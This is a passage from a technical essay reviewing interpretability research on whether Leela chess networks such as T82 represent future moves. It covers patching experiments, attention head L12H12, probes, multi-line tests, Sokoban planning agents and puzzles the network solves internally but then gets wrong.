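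They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, since even the small network expects it. Alternatively, removing the opponent's best reply from the calculation may not hurt the 1st move, because a move looks no worse when the opponent defends badly. The second explanation fits many lines but not the running example, where the mate depends on Black's capture opening the h-file. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found no significant direct effect of a separate 2nd move's target square, although probes could detect the move. This favours the idea that the network has the information but doesn't store it where patching a single square would expose it.

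### One attention head that links the two squares

If information on h4 influences a move to g6, an attention head has to carry it there. Jenner and colleagues therefore patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights is the one that carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. If the head had no preference among pairs of squares, this would happen in about one puzzle in 4,000. Jenner and colleagues say the head moves information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the game to an earlier one. The network does this within a single pass over one position.

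They then set only that weight, one of the network's 1.5 million attention weights, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

Zeroing a weight puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal play, but that disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the damage, because removing the head's other 4,095 weights does less harm. Each square's weights sum to 1, so the head's weights sum to 64. The single weight accounts for at most 1 of that total, and the others account for at least 63.

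The head's location in layer 12 also fits the patching results. The 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, while the 1st move's target square matters most after layer 12. A head in layer 12 that copies information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's would produce this change.

But L12H12 can't be the whole mechanism. The "more than 10%" figure also means that zeroing the weight has an effect of less than 1.5 in most of the puzzles. In about 70% of them, it isn't the head's largest weight. Other heads may do the same job in those puzzles, or the network may find the move in another way.

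The results also depend on the kind of puzzle. When the 1st and 2nd moves have different target squares, the comparison reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the single one. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may have a different and less important function in these puzzles, because patching the head's whole output also has much less effect. Cruz likewise found that the head matters most when the first two moves share a square, especially in lines that end in mate.

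In the running example, the knight's move and Black's reply both land on g6, so the head could be sending information about the rook move there because of Black's reply rather than the knight's move. To check, Jenner and colleagues took the puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves have different target squares and blocked the transfer from the 3rd move's target to the 2nd move's target. This had even less effect than blocking the transfer to the 1st move's target. The 1st move's target therefore seems to be the one that matters, although the check relies on the puzzles where the head has the least effect.

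All these measurements use the policy output. In the published version, Jenner and colleagues repeated them with the value output, measuring the log odds of a win instead of the correct move. The results are similar, and ablating L12H12 lowers the log odds of a win by 0.49. They expected this because the policy and value heads share nearly all of the network. The result is still useful because a policy could learn that a sacrifice on g6 is often worth playing without the network computing that this one wins. The drop in the value output suggests that information from the 3rd move's square also affects the network's estimate of the game's result.

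### Heads that follow the way pieces move

Many of T82's attention heads have patterns that look like the moves of a particular piece. In a "knight head", each square exchanges information mostly with the squares a knight's move away. Jenner and colleagues inspected the patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads (78 of the 360 heads), spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. They found few queen heads and suspect that the network combines rook and bishop heads for queens. They left out pawns, which move and capture differently, and kings, because few of the puzzles begin with a king move.

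The existence of these heads isn't surprising, because T82's input already describes, for every square, which other squares some piece could reach from there in one move. It also isn't evidence of look-ahead, because a network needs the same geometry to compute what the pieces attack now.

Jenner and colleagues suspected that the heads are also used to work out what a piece would do after a future move. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 along the rank and the file, including to the black king's square. To test this, they blocked all information leaving the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes that move, and they left the connection between the move's target and source squares intact. In the example, information from h4 can then pass through the rook heads only to d4, so the network can still represent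 that the rook may go to h4 but should lose what the rook would do there.

The experiment used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, so that there were later moves left to work out. The running example ends in mate on the 3rd move, so it serves only as an illustration. The intervention lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

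This covers many more puzzles than the single-weight intervention in L12H12, but the intervention is also much larger. For a rook, it removes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or about 1,800 in all, and it acts throughout the network instead of in one late layer.

The comparison with other pieces' heads is the most informative part because it shows that what matters about h4 is mainly which piece will move there, and that piece is not there yet in the original position. If h4 mattered just because it was near the king or because an important piece stood on it, we would expect the bishop and knight heads to carry some of that information too.

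The random square is a less useful control because it usually has nothing to do with the tactics in the position. A stricter test would block another square that the same rook could reach but shouldn't go to. If that did as much damage, the rook heads might just be tracking every move the rook could make. Jenner and colleagues say that these heads probably have many simpler functions, and that other heads that don't specialise in one type of piece are likely to take part in look-ahead too.

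### A probe for the 3rd move

Patching and ablation show that the 3rd move's target square matters, but they don't directly show that the network has worked out what the 3rd move is. For this Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12, which seems to pick out the 3rd move's target from the 1st move's target. The probe assigns each square *y* a probability of being the 3rd move's target:

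P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

Here t₁ is the target square of the 1st move, which the researchers can take from the policy, and t₃ is the target of the 3rd. The vector h_y holds the 768 activations at square *y*, and h_t₁ holds those at the 1st move's target. U and V are learned tables of numbers that condense these vectors to 32 entries each. The dot product of the two short vectors is the square's score, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The constant c has no effect if it is the same for every square. The probe is called bilinear because its score is linear in each of the two vectors separately.

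Suppose there are two entries instead of 32, and g6 gives (1, 2), h4 gives (1, 1) and a1 gives (1, −1). The score of h4 is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the score of a1 is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. The softmax then makes h4 e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as a1.

A second probe of the same form predicts the source square from the activations at the 3rd move's target. Jenner and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest.

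After layer 12, the first probe predicts the correct target square in 92% of the test puzzles. The same kind of probe trained on a T82 with random weights is correct in 15%. A random guess among the 64 squares would be correct 1.6% of the time, so the board position alone provides a little information about the target square. The abstract describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but the plotted result covers only the target square, and a full move also includes a source square.

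However, the probe could be using other information from the trained network. The network's activations probably encode which squares the player's pieces can reach and which of those squares are near the enemy king. A probe might combine these facts about the current position to find the most promising square for an attack, even if the network hasn't selected a move there. An untrained network wouldn't supply these facts in usable form, so the 15% baseline can't rule out this explanation.

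The puzzle filter makes this explanation less convincing, because it keeps only puzzles in which the small network gives the correct 3rd move a probability of at most 10%, even starting from the position just before that move. If simple facts about reachable squares were enough to find the move, the small network should find it more often.

Jenner told Filan that if he had only the probe, he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about the network's mechanism. He also described an attempt to connect the probe with the interventions by subtracting the direction that the probe had found. This often harmed the network's play, but so did other changes of similar size. The team has not shown that adding such a direction makes the network choose a different move. The ablations and the probe concern the same squares, but nobody has shown that the network uses the exact pattern of activations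 that the probe detects.

### Look-ahead or patterns several moves long

A commenter on the post about the study by Jenner and colleagues accepts the measurements but disputes the conclusion, arguing that T82 has learned to recognise patterns that extend over several moves. It may have learned that Ng6 is often strong when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8, and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it learns exceptions, such as that the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network also needs information about h4, so interfering with that square would harm its play just as it does in the experiments.

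The commenter reserves "look-ahead" for a general procedure that plays through the predicted moves and evaluates the resulting position. Such a procedure would find that a bishop can block the mate even if no training game contained that defence, whereas a learned pattern would require examples of it. The commenter concludes that these methods can't distinguish look-ahead from learned patterns, even in principle.

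Jenner replied that there is a continuum between them. At one end, a network memorises that Ng6 works with particular pieces on particular squares. It could also apply the same knowledge to a king in the opposite corner, or learn more generally that the pawn on h7 can't really protect g6 because capturing would open the file. The more it generalises like this, the closer it gets to a general algorithm. He guesses that T82 is somewhere in the middle. His main evidence that it isn't near the memorising end is that its attention heads seem to do the same job in a wide range of positions.

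Part of this disagreement is about what "lookahead" means. Jenner and colleagues define it as representing a specific future move in a way that affects the network's present choice. A learned pattern that includes "the rook will land on h4" would satisfy that definition. The commenter asks how well the ability extends to unfamiliar positions, which none of the experiments measures. All the puzzles come from ordinary human games, and the filters don't separate familiar tactics from unfamiliar ones.

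The commenter proposed an experiment to test whether a network plays through its own moves or relies on patterns. Someone could train a network to choose moves and, separately, to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. The mate-prediction data would leave out one tactical theme that the move data includes. A network that plays through its own moves should still recognise these mates, while one that relies on patterns should miss them. Jenner expected a network to succeed if the theme was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates. He also pointed out that if both outputs share most of the network, success might come from that sharing, making the result harder to interpret.

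### What Jenner and colleagues leave open

The experiments don't show which algorithm the network uses. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. The network might start from a promising future move, such as a mate on h4, and search for a present move that prepares it. Or it might evaluate several present moves by the best follow-up to each. Either algorithm would make h4 important and need a connection from h4 to g6.

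The second possibility would involve comparing lines, which Jenner and colleagues call search. They say they did not test for it. Every puzzle in their set has one clearly best line, and they looked only for that line. A network could look ahead without searching, for instance by checking one promising line and playing a safe-looking move instead if that line fails. Jenner suspects that T82 sometimes compares lines. Cruz later tested this and also looked for moves further ahead.

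It is also unclear how much look-ahead contributes to T82's strength. In his post about the research, Jenner says the mechanisms seem to be much rarer in randomly chosen positions, though he calls this an anecdotal impression. A large part of playing well is making good decisions in ordinary positions, and those advantages add up over a game. In the interview, he guessed that some look-ahead always happens, but that rules of thumb often determine the move first. If so, blocking look-ahead in those positions would not change the move, and these experiments would not detect it.

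## How many moves ahead, and along how many lines?

Jenner and colleagues tested only the 3rd move of a single line of play. A strong human player often calculates further and weighs several candidate moves. Cruz ran the same kinds of experiment on T82 to find out whether the network also represents later moves and alternative lines.

### Patterns, a single line or a search

T82 might solve its puzzles in at least three ways, and an experiment can tell them apart only where they predict different results.

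The network might have learned a huge number of patterns. Each would respond to some arrangement of pieces and raise or lower a move's score, and the total would usually favour a good move without any lookahead. Such a network should do well on familiar tactics, even long ones, and poorly on unfamiliar ones, even short ones. Interfering with a future move's target square should do no more damage than interfering with other squares, unless the patterns involve that square.

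The network might instead look ahead along a single line. It would then represent the later moves of that line, and removing one of these representations would lower its rating of the first move. It would not represent the later moves of a rival line, so if the first line failed, it would have to rely on a rule of thumb.

The network might instead search internally, working out two or more lines and choosing among them by judging where each one leads. If so, making the end of one line worse should shift the choice to another. A search also has to allow for the opponent's best reply, so interfering with information about that reply should harm the network's play.

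A collection of patterns can produce exact answers. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics rather than one general procedure. For example, one heuristic might narrow the answer to a range and another might determine its last digit, until only one candidate is left. The finding doesn't show how a chess network works, since the networks and their training are so different. But it does mean that accurate answers to hard problems are poor evidence that a network uses an algorithm, even when one as simple as adding two numbers would work.

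### Grouping puzzles by shared squares

Jenner and colleagues had noticed that the effects they measured were stronger when the first two moves landed on the same square. Cruz turned this into a system for sorting puzzles. The first move's target square gets the number 1, and each new square gets the next number. The running example, 1. Ng6+ hxg6 2. Rh4#, belongs to set 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three target squares differ. In a 122 puzzle, the opponent moves a piece to a new square and the player captures it there.

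For lines of three and five moves, Cruz reused the roughly 22,000 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had selected. Another 2,200 puzzles have lines of exactly seven moves, which were scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filters for them. The small network could give the first move a probability of up to 20%, and Cruz dropped the condition on how it rated the opponent's reply. T82 still had to give each of the first three moves a probability of at least 50%, but Cruz lists no such condition for the fifth and seventh moves, so in some of these puzzles T82 might not find the later moves even if it reached the positions where they should be played.

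Cruz reports patching results only for sets with more than 50 puzzles, and gives most of the effect sizes as plots. One exception is L12H12, the attention head that often links the target square of the 3rd move to that of the 1st. Patching its output in set 112 lowers the log odds of the correct move by 0.73, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. This is the largest effect of any head in any set of three-move puzzles.

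In set 111, where all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 (L11H10 and L11H13) matter more. No single head has a strong effect on sets 122 and 123. So the best-known part of T82's look-ahead mechanism mainly explains one family of tactics, in which the player gives up a piece and then strikes elsewhere.

### The 5th and 7th moves

Patching the 5th move's target square lowers the log odds of the correct first move in most sets of five-move puzzles, but by very different amounts. The effect is strong in set 11223, where the opponent captures on the target squares of the player's first two moves and the player's last move goes to a new square. It is moderate in set 11234, where the opponent's second reply goes to a square that no other move targets. It is barely visible in set 11233, where the player's last move captures the piece the opponent just moved.

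Three-move puzzles follow the same order, with 112 ahead of 123 and 123 ahead of 122. Cruz concludes that the network probably handles the 3rd and 5th moves with similar mechanisms. L12H12's behaviour supports this, because in set 11223 it carries information from the 5th move's target square to the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. If T82 had memorised separate combinations, there would be no particular reason for one head to treat moves 3, 4 and 5 as it treats moves 1, 2 and 3.

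This is probably the best evidence in the study for a general mechanism, though Cruz derived the rule from the same plots that support it. In set 12334, the rule wrongly predicts that L12H12 will mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, when it mostly carries information from the 3rd's. For the 7th move, the predicted order only partly holds.

Cruz found two more heads that matter in five-move puzzles, L12H17 and L13H3. Unlike L12H12, L12H17 is more important in lines that don't end in mate. But both new heads mainly carry information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st's. They let researchers see look-ahead in more positions, but don't extend its depth.

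The evidence for the 7th move is much weaker. Cruz describes the effect of patching its target square as small but not negligible in most sets, and L12H12 carries a little information from that square to the 1st move's target square in three of them. In set 1123456, a probe's accuracy falls with each later move by the player, and for the 7th it is only slightly higher than on a network with random weights. The looser filters may explain some of this decline, because a probe can't decode a move that T82 hasn't computed.

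Even a clear result for the 7th move would leave the pattern explanation open. One of the best-known combinations in chess, a form of smothered mate, is exactly seven moves long:

1\. Nf7+ Kg8 2. Nh6+ Kh8 3. Qg8+ Rxg8 4. Nf7#

Many club players know the whole sequence by heart, so they can name its last move without calculating. (Cruz's set excludes this line because its 1st and 7th moves share a target square.) A network that recognised such a combination might also have information about the final square in its activations. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether T82 plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

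As with the opponent's first reply, patching a separate target square for the second reply, the 4th move, has no significant direct effect, although probes can detect the move. But in set 12345, the 4th move is harder to predict than the 5th. If the network worked through the line in order, it would need the 4th move before it could choose the 5th. Perhaps it first finds good squares for its own pieces and works out the replies only roughly. In some lines, the 5th move is also a threat that works against several replies, which would make it easier to predict than the reply.

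A representation of later moves may also have little influence on the choice. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports an experiment on language models that write out their reasoning before choosing a move in a game. Researchers deleted the passages on whole branches of play, then restored them one depth at a time. Once the passages about the immediate move were back, restoring the deeper ones reduced the share of changed moves by at most 2.1 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from the controls. Written reasoning is very different from T82's activations, and patching shows that information about the 5th move does affect T82's choice. But the patching effect and the probe are both weak for the 7th move, so it is quite possible that T82 represents that move but the representation hardly affects its choice.

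### The limit set by fifteen layers

Calculating a line move by move takes a sequence of steps, which T82 has to fit into a single pass through 15 layers. If each move needed two layers, one to work out where a piece goes and one to pass on the consequences, a seven-move line would use 14 layers and leave one for everything else. The actual number of layers per move is unknown, and the network could use fewer by recognising a short combination as a single step. It could also work on several lines in the same layers, so the limit applies more to depth than to the number of lines. Leela's full engine avoids this limit by searching.

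Results on forced mates show how a Leela network's accuracy changes with depth. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4, the newer network that they call Chessformer, without search. They counted a puzzle as solved only if the network's preferred move kept the forced mate at every turn.

| Forced mate in | Moves by both players | Puzzles | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20,000 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 20,000 | 98.8% |
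| 3 | 5 | 20,000 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 7 | 20,000 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 9 | 4,465 | 58.0% |

The decline in accuracy exaggerates the effect of depth, because a mate in five requires five correct decisions. After the first, a mate in four remains. If these mates in four are as hard as the others, BT4 finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three, so first-move accuracy also falls with depth, but more slowly.

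The figures also depend on how researchers choose and score the puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% on 5,000 mate-in-five puzzles for the same network. Miłosz and colleagues report a lower figure, even though they excluded puzzles where mate actually takes more than five moves, which should have made their set easier.

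BT4 finds the first move of a nine-move line in three cases out of four, but it may do so without looking nine moves ahead. A check that drives the king into the open is often right, and a network can learn this without representing the final position. The number of layers can't explain every failure, since Miłosz and colleagues raised BT4's accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81% with about 2,000 further steps of self-play training and no added layers.

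### Two lines in one position

To test whether T82 considers alternatives, Cruz looked for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. In each line, it also had to give at least 70% to the reply and to the third move. One of the lines had to be the puzzle's solution, neither could be a mate in two, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Of about 4.06 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. The published patching results cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, or 267 in all.

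The altered positions for patching had to make the first moves of both lines, A and B, much less attractive while keeping them legal. Patching the target square of B's first move raised the odds of A's first move in every group, as expected, because the policy head computes the score of B's first move partly from that square. More informatively, patching the target square of B's 3rd move often raised the odds of A's first move too, and the same happened with the lines swapped. T82 therefore seems to use information about a later move on each of two lines, which a network that looked ahead along only one line would not do.

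This still doesn't show that the network compares the lines, because the policy's probabilities have to add up to 1. Suppose A and B start with equal scores and a probability of 50% each. If patching lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, although A's score hasn't changed. Two calculations that never interact would produce the same result. The only comparison would happen in the final softmax, as it does in a network with no look-ahead.

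Cruz did not measure the moves' raw scores, which would help to separate these cases. If damage to line B also changed the score of A's first move, the two lines would have to interact before the final step. A more direct test, which Cruz also did not run, would leave both lines playable but change what one of them wins, say a rook instead of a queen, and check whether the network's preference changes accordingly.

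Cruz's findings on L12H12 fit better with the network calculating each line separately. In the two-line puzzles, the head carries information from the square of the 3rd move to the square of the 1st within each line, with no significant exchange between the lines. It often does this for the correct line even when T82 prefers another move, which agrees with Sandmann and colleagues' results on puzzles that T82 gets wrong.

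Cruz did see some exchange between lines in a few handmade positions with two mates in two. None of the 4 million Lichess puzzles was like this, and Cruz suggests that T82's training may never have included such a position. But Lichess selects puzzles with only one winning move, so their absence from the collection is weak evidence that they are rare in games. In at least one of the handmade positions, T82 played neither mate. These cases are too few and too unusual to show that the network normally compares lines.

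The closest thing to a test of how a Leela network handles competing moves is a 2026 study of BT4 by Lin and colleagues. They broke the network's computation down into features, units that each respond to something fairly specific. They then picked out the 100 features with the most influence on each of the two most probable moves in a position. The two sets shared about 13 features on average, an overlap of 7.05% when measured as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in at least one set. The overlap was only 1.63%, or about three features, in positions where the network clearly preferred one move. It rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

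Lin and colleagues also switched off earlier features in the positions with a clear preference. This changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but features for the other move by only 1.8%. They call this parallel reasoning. The result supports the idea that the network evaluates candidate moves largely independently, as we might expect from the design of the policy head. However, the features belong to first moves rather than to whole lines, so either two separate look-aheads or two separate sets of patterns could produce the same numbers. The measurements also suggest that BT4 does little, if any, comparison of lines before the softmax in positions where one move clearly stands out.

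### A stricter test in Sokoban

Researchers have gone further with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, and one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead matters a lot. The best-studied agent, called DRC, learned by trial and error, without being given a search program or a model of how its actions change the board. It is a recurrent network, which means it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

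Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read the agent's plan from its activations and examined how the plan formed inside the network. They then intervened on the plan and confirmed that it affected the agent's behaviour. During training, such plans emerged at about the same time as the agent's ability to do better when it had extra time to compute. The planning process closely resembled a search that works from both ends of a path at once, with several paths in parallel, though this comparison is qualitative.

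In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how the agent represents its future positions and actions. They also analysed the weights of the network's convolutions to explain how it constructs a plan.

Probes can read the 3rd move of a line from T82's activations with high accuracy, but researchers have only partly traced how the line takes shape. Probes for later moves generally become more accurate from layer to layer and peak around layer 13. This shows when the information becomes easy to read, not how the network arrives at it.

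The chess interventions mostly remove or disrupt information and make a good move less likely. Cruz's two-line experiment comes closer to changing a plan, because damaging one line often pushes T82 towards the other. However, both moves were already strong candidates. A full equivalent would be to write a different future move into the activations and see T82 switch to the first move that prepares it. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz reports such a result.

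Sokoban is easier to study in some ways. It has no opponent, so a plan is a path rather than a set of answers to possible replies. Because DRC keeps its state between moves, researchers can also compare a plan with what the agent later does. T82 keeps no state between positions and can't use extra computation on harder ones.

The largest gap is in the mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues identified weights that build a plan, but neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz identified the parts of T82 that find a future move. The attention heads they describe pass on information about that move or help work out its consequences.

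## Puzzles the network solves inside and then gets wrong

Jenner and colleagues showed that T82 uses future moves, but only in puzzles it solves. A network could represent a winning line and still play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether T82 refines its choice of move smoothly from layer to layer. Their 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, focuses on puzzles where the right move is T82's top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the output.

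### Reading a move off every layer

The logit lens estimates what a network would output if it stopped early. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running set of activations, so intermediate activations have roughly the same format as the final ones, and researchers can feed them straight into the output head. For T82, this gives a probability for every legal move after each layer.

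The method needed a change for Leela, because T82 rescales the running activations twice in each layer:

h′ = Norm(α · h + attention(h))

h″ = Norm(α · h′ + feedforward(h′))

Here h holds one square's activations and α is a constant of about 2.34. Norm rescales these activations to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each by a learned factor. The activations after layer 10 haven't gone through the later rescalings, so they aren't in the form the policy head normally receives. Sandmann and colleagues therefore ran the later layers with their attention and feed-forward outputs set to zero, which leaves only the rescaling. They also removed the constants the later layers would add. Keeping the constants in the Norm steps changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

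A readout from layer 10 shows which move would rank first if the later layers contributed nothing. It isn't a decision that T82 makes along the way, and the policy head was never trained on input without those later contributions. The tuned lens, another version of the method, addresses this problem by training a small translator for each layer. But the translators learn to reproduce the final output, so they would tend to hide any disagreement between an early layer and the last one.

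### Strength by layer

T82's layers run from 0 to 14, so layer 13 is the second to last. Sandmann and colleagues treated each readout as a player that always chooses its top move, and had every pair play 400 games.

| Readout | Input | 0 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,117 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly up to layer 5, then by only 89 points over the next five layers. It rises by 1,151 points from layer 11 to the end. The last layer alone adds about 600, enough for the full network to score about 97% against the layer-13 readout. The readouts showed a similar pattern when they played on Lichess.

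In the patching experiments, the 3rd move's target square matters most around layers 10 and 11, so the slow middle stretch isn't evidence that those layers do little. The middle layers may be working out facts that the policy head can't use until a later layer turns them into a preference for a move, and the lens wouldn't show such facts.

T82's ranking of the moves also changes a great deal across layers. Its correlation with the final ranking stays low until about layer 12, while the policy's overall certainty hardly changes, so the network doesn't pick a move early and then raise its probability.

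One puzzle that T82 solves has the same idea as the running example, with Black attacking: 1... Ng3+ 2. hxg3 Rh6#. Quiet queen moves rank highest in the input readout, and captures rank highest in the early layers. The knight sacrifice leads at layer 6 with 27%, falls behind a queen check that loses the queen, and leads again at layer 11. At layer 12, the top move is Rh6, the mating move played one turn too early, with 52%. This could be a trace of look-ahead, though Sandmann and colleagues read it as an ordinary attacking rook move. In the final output, the sacrifice has 88%.

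### Forgotten puzzles

In that puzzle, the right move dropped back and then recovered. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the solution is the top move at some earlier layer but not in the final output. In their main example, Black can mate in two, starting with a queen capture on f1.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
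| Qxf1+ (mates) | 45.7% | 66.5% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Qxh2+ | 23.8% | 23.6% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Qc8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

T82 finally retreats the queen to c8, a move that gets little weight before layer 13. If we run the network on the position after each move, its value output gives Black a 99.8% chance of winning after Qxf1+ and a 98.9% chance of losing after Qc8.

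The lead at layer 0 can't come from calculating the mate, because the network has barely begun to combine information from different squares. The early layers rate captures highly in general, including the losing one on h2. At layer 12, the right capture jumps to 88% and the wrong one nearly disappears. This layer contains L12H12, the attention head that links the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's.

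To collect such cases, Sandmann and colleagues applied filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. They call the filters identical, but their stated limits for the small network are stricter, at under 5% for the first move and over 70% for the reply. T82 also had to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the line had reached it, which excludes puzzles where T82 fails to find the follow-up. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that T82 solves.

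In 87.3% of the puzzles, the forgotten solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. About 77% of the solutions' first moves give check and 78% are captures, while T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. The filters favour sacrifices, so an unfiltered set gives a more useful comparison. Among 10,000 general puzzles, sacrifices occur in 57% of the forgotten ones and 26% of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations.

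The definition is loose. A puzzle counts as forgotten if its solution ranks first at any earlier layer, and because the early layers favor captures, some solutions will rank first there by chance. At layer 13, the solution ranks first in 3,781 of the forgotten puzzles, or 44%. These cases are more convincing because only one layer remains. Sandmann and colleagues trace most of the loss within that layer to its feed-forward network, reporting that 63.4% of forgotten puzzles are still solved after the attention step just before it.

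T82's value output raises another doubt about whether the network has "solved" these puzzles. In 97.0% of them, T82 rates the position after the solution above the position after the move it chose, but this requires running the network again on the new positions. In the puzzle position itself, T82 predicts a win with an average probability of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles.

Sandmann and colleagues explain this low value by the policy. The average win probability after each legal move, weighted by the policy's probability of playing it, is 23.0%, close to the direct prediction. The explanation fits these numbers, but T82 learned its value output from games that engines played with search, and search nearly always finds the winning move in these puzzles. An accurate value output would therefore predict a likely win. By the last layer, the network seems to have lost the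 correct evaluation along with the move, or never to have had a clear one.

### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions and the early layers find the solution by rules of thumb. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects.

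Patching the 3rd move's target square again has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, until the effect moves to the 1st move's target square after layer 11. Zeroing a single attention weight in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6% of them, this one weight matters more than the head's other 4,095 weights together. Probes find the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Two of the extra heads that Cruz identified, L12H17 and L13H3, behave much like L12H12, while two heads in layer 11 have no visible effect.

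Sandmann and colleagues attribute the smaller effects to the solution's low starting probability, which leaves "less log-odds to lose". This can't be the whole reason, because log odds have no lower limit. If an intervention lowers a move's score by 1 and leaves the other moves' scores unchanged, the move's log odds fall by exactly 1, whatever its starting probability.

For patching, the choice of altered positions may explain more. In a solved puzzle, the alteration had to lower the solution's probability below 10%, which is a drop of about 3.6 in log odds from the median of 79.5%. In a forgotten puzzle, a drop of 1 was enough, so the drop that any one square could account for was often smaller. The L12H12 experiment doesn't use altered positions, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, and look-ahead may really be a little weaker in the forgotten puzzles.

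Sandmann and colleagues separately tested whether look-ahead puts the solution first before the network drops it. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the solution ranked first at layer 13. When they set the L12H12 weight to zero and read out layer 13 again, the solution lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they instead removed all the head's other weights. When they also removed the matching weight in L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control.

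These percentages are lower bounds, since the information can take other routes through the network. But the solution often led the other moves only narrowly at layer 13, where its median probability was 39%, so a small disturbance could change the ranking. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead "operates normally" in forgotten puzzles. The tests support the weaker claim that information about the winning line is present and affects the output in most of these puzzles, and that it decides the layer-13 choice in a good share of them.

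### A shift towards safe play

T82 often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safe play. They call this a "safety prior", a learned tendency to protect the king and avoid risk.

They measured it with concept preference, which is the average change in a concept that a layer's policy would produce. For a position s and a layer ℓ,

Δc(ℓ) = Σ π(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)]

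The sum runs over all legal moves m. Here π(m) is the probability the layer's readout gives to m, and c is one of Stockfish 8's evaluation terms, from the player's side. Unlike a probe, this measures which moves a layer favours, whether or not the concept is present in its activations.

Suppose a position has two legal moves. A quiet move improves the player's king safety by 20 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a sacrifice worsens it by 30. A layer that gives the quiet move 30% probability has a king-safety preference of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 30 = −15. A later layer that gives it 80% has a preference of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = +10, a shift towards king safety.

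Sandmann and colleagues computed this for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, these preferences weaken, while preferences for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grow. In the final output, all four preferences are about equal.

T82 becomes less aggressive with depth, but it doesn't end up clearly more defensive than aggressive. The absolute values are hard to compare between concepts because many terms are zero in many positions. The same layers also add more than a thousand Elo points. Weak players often attack recklessly and overlook threats, so we would expect some shift away from aggression in any network whose play improves from layer to layer. The shift fits both a blunt preference for safety and better judgement of which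 attacks work.

### Steering against safe play

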